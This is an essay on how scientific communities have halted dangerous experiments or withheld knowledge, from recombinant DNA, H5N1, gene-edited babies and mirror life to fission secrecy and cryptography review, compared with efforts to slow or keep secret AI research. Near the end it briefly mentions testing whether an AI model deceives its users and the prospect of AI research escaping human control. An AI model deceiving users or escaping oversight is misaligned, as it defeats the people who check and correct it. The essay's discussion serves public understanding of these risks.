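The physicists who boycotted SDI and the Japanese professors who avoided defence money refused a sponsor. Biologists have more often tried to stop a type of experiment, whoever pays for it, until someone can show that it is safe. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the halts on experiments with recombinant DNA and the H5N1 bird flu virus. One man secretly broke the halt on heritable changes to the human genome, and nobody yet has the skill to break the one on mirror life.

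### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to the DNA of another and copy the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, a dangerous gene might spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, shelved a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli* after a colleague objected.

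In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter to *Science*, Berg and ten other biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For putting animal genes into bacteria, they asked only for care. The signers had something to lose, since two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique. They also acknowledged that the danger was only potential.

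Although the signers could not punish anyone, they wrote on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to start work on rules. A biologist who ignored them might well have worried about the next grant. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to make sure, though anyone who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it by publishing.

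In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous ones should wait. The executive committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the Academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that May. Biologists could also make the work safer by using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama began breeding one.

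The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes the historian Luis Campos as saying that the participants did not begin to set guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months for most of the work. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates it from 1974 to 1976, apparently counting up to June 1976, when the NIH issued its own rules.

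The NIH's new rules on recombinant DNA bound only those who took its money, but the NIH could enforce them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as experiments multiplied and nobody fell ill from them.

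### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Campos notes that technical discussions dominated and that nobody talked about the people the technology would affect. On this view, the biologists gave up a few experiments for a few months and in return kept the right to govern themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's wider meaning as still controversial.

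Berg and other defenders of the meeting reply that safety was the question that had stopped the work, that the participants knew something about it, and that they had only a few days. A longer agenda might have produced no agreement. This is a persuasive defense of the meeting, but the public remained concerned. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the experiments go ahead with a few extra precautions, so including the public would not necessarily have led to a ban.

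The omission of weapons is harder to defend. Around the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation whose scientists later engineered dangerous bacteria to resist antibiotics, which was close to the first type of experiment in the letter. A longer discussion in California would not have stopped them, but their work shows that a norm among scientists who publish does little to restrain those who work in secret.

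### The H5N1 pause

The H5N1 flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. A US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details.

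On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day halt to some H5N1 research (Research Professional News, 2012). The halt covered work that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the live strains that already spread between ferrets (Asia Research News, *Correspondence*). The signers could still test viruses they found in nature. Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, the advisory board's chairman, and modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). The people who most wanted to do the research therefore helped decide what to stop and for how long.

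The 60-day pause lasted a year because governments needed more time to decide on precautions. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) noted in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment adequate. Canada, by contrast, required the highest level. In January 2013 the signers declared the pause over in Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues' *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, saying its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others. Researchers who depended on US funding still had to wait for new rules governing it.

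Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which delayed follow-up work by about a year. It did not delay the results that had caused the alarm, because both teams had already finished those experiments. Both papers appeared in full in 2012, after the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its mind.

The US government later imposed a longer halt. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments of this kind on flu and two coronaviruses. The researchers could not end this halt by writing to a journal, as they had the earlier one, and the government did not lift it until December 2017.

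### Gene-edited babies

A person whose genome was changed as an early embryo passes the change to their descendants. By 2015 a cheap and fairly precise tool called CRISPR had made such changes practical. That October UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should alter human genomes only for medical reasons and only in ways that descendants would not inherit (UN News (2015)). In December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter.

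The organisers' closing statement called it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the particular use. It allowed laboratory research on embryos that nobody would use to start a pregnancy, and it set no time limit or penalties. Some countries had stricter laws. *The Genome Testing Act (GTA) of 2026*, a guide for student debaters, explains that a clause in the United States budget bars the Food and Drug Administration from even reviewing an application to edit embryos for reproduction.

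He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019. Doctors can already keep a father's HIV from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the edits exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit.

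Several American scientists had known something of He Jiankui's plans. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, heard of the idea in 2016 and urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, another Stanford researcher, heard early in 2018 and told him that he strongly disapproved. That April, He Jiankui emailed Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, to say that a woman was pregnant. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more, according to emails the Associated Press later obtained. Mello remained an adviser to the company until after the births became public.

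The scientists who knew of He's plans had fairly ordinary reasons for not stopping him. Porteus hoped that scolding He had worked, and later wished he had alerted senior scientists in China. Quake accepted He's assurance that a hospital ethics committee had approved the work. Scientists also expect to keep a colleague's unpublished research confidential, and there was no organisation to warn. Stanford investigated its own staff and found no misconduct. Baltimore told the Hong Kong summit that the births were "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

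Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, but his punishment came from the state. His university dismissed him in January 2019. In December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the three had forged the ethics approval. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty of their own. Implanting them has been a specific crime in China since 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

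The norm against creating gene-edited babies has held up better since He Jiankui's announcement than the scandal suggests. No other team had confirmed the birth of a gene-edited baby by the end of 2025, although staff at thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics could attempt it. With so many capable people, someone is likely to violate the norm even if nearly everyone is trustworthy. Commercial interest is also growing. A Dubai fertility clinic asked He for training within weeks of his announcement, and in 2025 two American start-ups said they would research embryo editing, one of them with about $30 million.

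### Mirror life

Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror images of many such molecules. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems and the viruses and predators that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

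Biologists at first wanted to make a mirror cell. According to Ornes, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation at a 2019 workshop. The foundation then awarded $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. John Glass, who also attended the workshop, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to worry while studying the risks. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other experts, who could not reassure him either.

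In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some gave up their own projects. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, say they began work on a mirror cell around 2018. Their change of mind is better evidence of sincerity than a signature from someone in another field.

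Others took up the warning over the next two years. Participants at a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar signed a similar appeal, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), several American funders refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused.

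The US government went furthest. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. That category includes creating mirror organisms and making pathogens more transmissible, and the flu researchers had halted the latter work for only a year. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), some infectious disease experts said the policy could leave the country less ready for outbreaks.

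The training organisation CITI Program notes that the policy does not ban privately funded work and that such a ban would require a new law. No binding global prohibition exists either, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Glass fears that a drug company might one day promise to build mirror life and keep it safely contained (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*).

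Even scientists who accept the danger disagree about how early to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is working to build one, according to Smithsonian magazine. He argues that it could make useful drugs more efficiently and that it is far from being a living cell. At a September 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas suggested that the ribosome might be a red line, although he ranks mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

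Ellington expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones (Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Researchers can test how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to fully settle whether it would spread. The blog post *Mirror Life* reports the complaint that biologists have raised such alarms since recombinant DNA and the disasters never came. That record is a good reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, but heeding a false alarm would do unusually little harm here. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror bacteria, because chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules without them.

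So far the moratorium covers something nobody can yet do. The scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and Ireland reports that they know of nobody now trying to make one. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, write that some laboratories have named it as a goal, and warn that there may be few reliable signs before someone succeeds.

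Related research continues. In July 2026 Adamala's team announced a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that feeds, grows and reproduces (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026). The Straits Times article cites this cell, and a warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that powerful AI could speed up the work, as signs that there may be less time left than people had thought. The new US policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

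### Which conditions mattered?

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Edited babies | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | Few, but growing | Very few | Many | None yet |
| Main source of money | Government | Government | Anyone, including the researcher | Government and foundations |
| Commercial reward | Distant in 1974 | Small | Potentially large | Small |
| Chance of early detection | Fair | Fair | Poor | Uncertain |
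| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Study of natural strains | Embryo testing, sperm washing | Chemical synthesis |
| Line between allowed and forbidden | Two listed types | Hard to predict in advance | Starting a pregnancy | Clear for organisms, disputed for ribosomes |

A clear line and a good substitute did not stop He Jiankui from starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2018. Everyone understood the difference between this and editing an embryo in a dish, and the parents had a safer way to have healthy children. The gene-editing norm differed from the two earlier halts mainly because more people could break it, and they depended less on funders. Investigators in Guangdong found that He had raised the money himself. Journals also had little hold over him, since they could refuse his paper but could not undo the births.

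The flu pause involved the fewest people capable of doing the work, yet it lasted only a year. Funders' control and the small size of the field help explain why researchers complied, but whether a halt lasted also depended on whether they wanted to resume the work. Fouchier and Kawaoka believed that their research would help the world prepare for a pandemic, and they could not learn from natural strains alone which mutations were dangerous. Adamala had less reason to return to mirror cells because she could pursue most of her scientific interests with ordinary ones.

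The moratorium on recombinant DNA probably held partly because commercial rewards came late. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, two years after he signed the letter. By 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again. If the race had begun three years earlier, Berg might have found it much harder to get everyone to stop.

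### How AI compares

People who want to slow AI often cite these cases. In March 2023 the organisers of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models named germline editing and gain-of-function research as precedents. Grace's essay on slowing AI lists the recombinant DNA moratorium too. She observes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although they have no agreement against it and it might make them more competitive. Adamala herself draws parallels with AI safety in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*.

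Like the flu research, frontier AI requires facilities that only a few organisations have. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so outsiders would probably notice a new competitor. But they cannot easily tell whether a data centre is being used to train a more dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, much as nobody outside He's circle could tell an edited pregnancy from an ordinary one.

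Funding and publication give outsiders much less leverage over frontier AI companies than over biologists. The companies pay for their research from sales and investment, so no agency can stop it by withholding grants, and they don't need a journal to accept their results. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to raise concerns as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI, and the financial reward for continuing is far larger than any flu laboratory could expect.

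AI also has no good substitute and no clear line between acceptable and dangerous systems. A chemist can make a mirror drug without a mirror bacterium, but the general ability that makes an AI model dangerous is much of what customers pay for. The 2023 letter set its limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and many ordinary products have since passed it. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it.

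The mirror-life biologists also acted earlier in their technology's development. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that there was still time to prepare for mirror life, whereas with AI "we're now playing catch-up". The biologists who gave up mirror cells were giving up a distant goal, while AI researchers would have to stop work that already earns their employers billions of dollars and that more than a billion people use.

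## Can a community keep dangerous knowledge to itself?

The biologists' moratoria stopped experiments, so nobody learned what those experiments would have shown. Specialists can also continue their research and keep the results from outsiders. Physicists tried this twice with nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1939 and 1940. The first attempt failed within weeks, and the second lasted until after the war.

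### Szilard's plea for silence

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. If fission releases more than one new neutron, these can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the physicists' letters and later interviews.

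On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission. He said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and reported in *Nature* in March that fission does release neutrons.

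The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that the secret could be kept.

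The US government's official history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to one letter that American physicists had sent to the *Physical Review* before all of them had joined the plan. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group expected someone else to publish first if it waited, and losing the credit might cost it the money to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department supported the plan, and the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They also thought the secret was already out, because a press release had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with the French group's discovery.

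On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two groups of German scientists wrote to theirs.

Weart considers this a disastrous failure. But German chemists had discovered fission, and their colleagues could probably have counted the neutrons soon anyway. The French paper also prompted British research, and British calculations later helped persuade the United States that a bomb was practical. A longer silence might therefore have delayed the Allied bomb as well as the German project.

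### The journal review of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. He also suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, because they had not yet established their reputations. The government committee on uranium did nothing, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

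In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step in making plutonium, without realising its connection to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, and he used this position to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers would pass harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers. He expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

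The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. The *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium. APS News (2024) describes the letters that preceded this.

Breit's proposal resembled the one Joliot-Curie had turned down, but France was now collapsing and physicists found secrecy easier to accept. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had an official position that Szilard lacked, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor. Breit could not have stopped a physicist in another country from publishing, but by then the other countries doing the most advanced work were at war and had their own reasons for secrecy.

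### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

The most famous of the withheld results concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must not absorb too many neutrons itself, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he complied after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request.

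In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that Fermi's figure could have led them to take a different approach. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes Germany's abandonment of graphite to an error by Bothe.

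*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements and reaches a different conclusion. Physicists measure a material's tendency to absorb neutrons in millibarns. A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible in graphite above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, which modern data correct to 7.7. That is so close to the limit that a reactor would have been impractically large. The best graphite in Fermi's first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, had a corrected value of 4.1.

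The American graphite was better mainly because its makers had found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. The coke, a residue of oil refining, contained little boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke for making steel.

Fermi's figure for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, and seeing it in print would have given Bothe good reason to suspect impurities in his graphite. But Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in 1939, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in the graphite a few months after Bothe's test. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. This evidence strongly suggests that withholding the figure gained the Allies much less than Weart supposed. It may still have helped them,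 since an earlier warning could have led the Germans to look for better materials before the war turned against them.

The secrecy about plutonium also gained little time. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing the prediction. That July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, later one of the Göttingen Eighteen, gave the German army a report with much the same idea.

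### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that physicists there were working on it in secret. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge him to take up the uranium problem, and complained that an official had ignored his earlier letters. The Americans had hardly hidden their censorship. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

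Flerov's letter probably made only a small difference. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have played some role. But Soviet intelligence had also obtained a secret British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project. In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered Soviet scientists to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

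Stalin began a crash programme only after Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Even so, the Soviets took four years to test their first bomb, about as long as the Americans had taken. Soviet scientists had to check everything Fuchs had told them, find uranium and build reactors in a country devastated by war. In both Germany and the Soviet Union, shortages of materials seem to have delayed the work more than gaps in knowledge did.

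### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard's plan needed every laboratory to agree, and one refused. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is likely to happen even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each release a dangerous discovery, and each will do so if and only if they think it would benefit the world. Their estimates of the benefit contain random errors. A harmful discovery will then be released if even one person mistakenly thinks it would be beneficial, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone will make that mistake.

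If each of n people independently discloses the secret with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 percent, this chance is 18 percent for 10 people, 64 percent for 50, and 98 percent for 200. A group of 200 would need to reduce p to about 0.03 percent to have a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues often share the same evidence and talk to each other. Suppose nobody publishes unless a misleading result reassures everyone, and there is a 10 percent chance of that happening. If it happens, each person has a 20 percent chance of publishing. Each person's overall chance is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of 50 publishes falls from 64 percent to 10 percent.

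Competition can have the opposite effect. Joliot-Curie's group was readier to publish because it expected others to do so, so adding more laboratories would have raised each one's chance of publishing (p) as well as their number (n). Joliot-Curie also wanted credit and funding, whereas the people in the model care only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues offer Rotblat as another possible example. He kept quiet about the neutrons in 1939, then told colleagues after war broke out, which they write set off the British bomb project. This exaggerates his role, since Thomson had already decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the government and begin experiments.

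The curse also works in reverse when one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. For example, the staff of a single company could block the conditional pledge for AI researchers.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Deliberation.** People who know the secret can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes telling more people is itself the danger.
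- **Discounting one's own optimism.** A person can ask how good disclosure would be if everyone else thought it a mistake. In one version of the model, someone acting alone should disclose whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four people, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.
- **Deferring to the group.** People can keep their own opinion but let a vote, a law or a chosen person decide. The 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse*, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

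Fermi deferred to the majority in 1939, and Breit's committee made such deference routine. Deference works only if the people deciding have good judgment, though. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. The principle is more persuasive for disclosures that nobody can undo, such as instructions for making a weapon, than for ideas that people can test and reject.

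### Reviewing cryptography papers

American cryptographers tried a voluntary review in peacetime. In the 1970s academics began to invent powerful codes. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The government first tried compulsion, as Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face up to two years in prison. After protests, it withdrew the order within months.

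A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel, then designed a milder system. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or obey. Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, feared it would lead to compulsory censorship.

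By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Researchers would cooperate when the agency asked for very little, but this is weak evidence that they would have suppressed an important discovery. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. MIT sent its papers to the agency and to other experts for comment at the same time, so any secret would already have been out by the time the NSA raised a concern. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, argued that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

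Wallerstein also doubted that the system would suit other subjects. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work as well as they did. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), later reviews of papers before publication and of talks at open meetings caused conflict between academics and the government.

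The history of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, suggests that even a well-kept secret may last only a few years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical method. GCHQ kept it almost entirely secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977, so the secrecy kept the idea from the rest of the world for about four years.

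### AI research from GPT-2 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, decided to keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It feared that a better understanding of AI might also help people build dangerous systems. MIRI announced the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) and confirmed in *2018 in Review* (2019) that it covered the institute's research overall. In 2020 MIRI concluded that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed, and it later turned to warning the public. Because outsiders never saw most of the work, they cannot tell whether keeping it private delayed anything.

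In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news, and released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Leahy's restraint made little difference once someone else went ahead, much as Bostrom and colleagues would have predicted. OpenAI gained about six months to look for misuse, but GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so the episode is a poor test of whether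 a staged release can prevent harm.

AI companies have since become more secretive, largely to protect their business. In 2023 OpenAI declined to reveal the size of GPT-4 or how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. By 2026 the leading American companies sold access to their best models but kept the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and most of their training methods private. Several Chinese companies continued to publish their models' weights.

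Rivals can still catch up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, with its weights and a paper describing the method. OpenAI's chief research officer acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Knowing that the approach worked presumably helped DeepSeek, just as knowing that an atomic bomb worked had helped Soviet physicists after Hiroshima. Employees who change jobs also take know-how with them.

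Secrecy of this kind mainly slows the companies that are behind. The leading company can build on its own results as fast as before, as American physicists did after 1940. It might use the longer lead to take more care or to stay ahead. To slow the technology itself, the leader has to stop working on it as well as stop publishing.

### Hiding risks along with methods

The main objection to secrecy is that it also hides risks from critics and safety researchers, who cannot find flaws in a system they cannot examine. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who helped declassify wartime research, reported that a committee on the subject was not convinced that concealing science could make the United States safer in the long run. Szilard himself later argued strongly for open publication.

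Secrecy can also keep insiders from correcting each other. The German army shared research reports only with people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's finding that his graphite contained boron. An AI company that restricts its research to small teams could likewise hide a safety problem from the employee best able to recognise it.

People who favour secrecy reply that a community can withhold instructions while publishing warnings. Physicists could have told the public that a uranium bomb might be possible without giving the properties of graphite. AI companies can let outside researchers test their models under confidentiality agreements and publish what they find. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report on the risks of new models, though they may redact trade secrets.

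This is a good reply when the warning and the instructions are separate. For instance, a test showing that a model deceives its users can be published without revealing how the company trained the model. But sometimes the same information serves as both. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November 2026 report was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Publishing it might have helped competitors go faster, but the public also needs such evidence to judge how soon AI research could escape human control.

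Companies also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing. Breit's reviewers had no product to protect, and the cryptographers could appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. An AI company that makes its own redactions has a financial interest in them, so outsiders have less reason to trust that it is withholding only what is dangerous.

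## Can governments or guilds confine the specialists themselves?

A specialist whose paper is withheld can still take a job abroad, so a government that wants to keep a technology to itself may try to control where its specialists live and whom they work for. These controls help only if outsiders cannot learn the work without those specialists.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Unlike a diagram, which can be mailed across a border, tacit knowledge moves with the people who have it and is lost if they die without training successors.

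MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb by stopping all design work for about two generations. A country that later wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent it, even with the old drawings in hand. They based this on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories and on the history of each country's programme. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the article in full.

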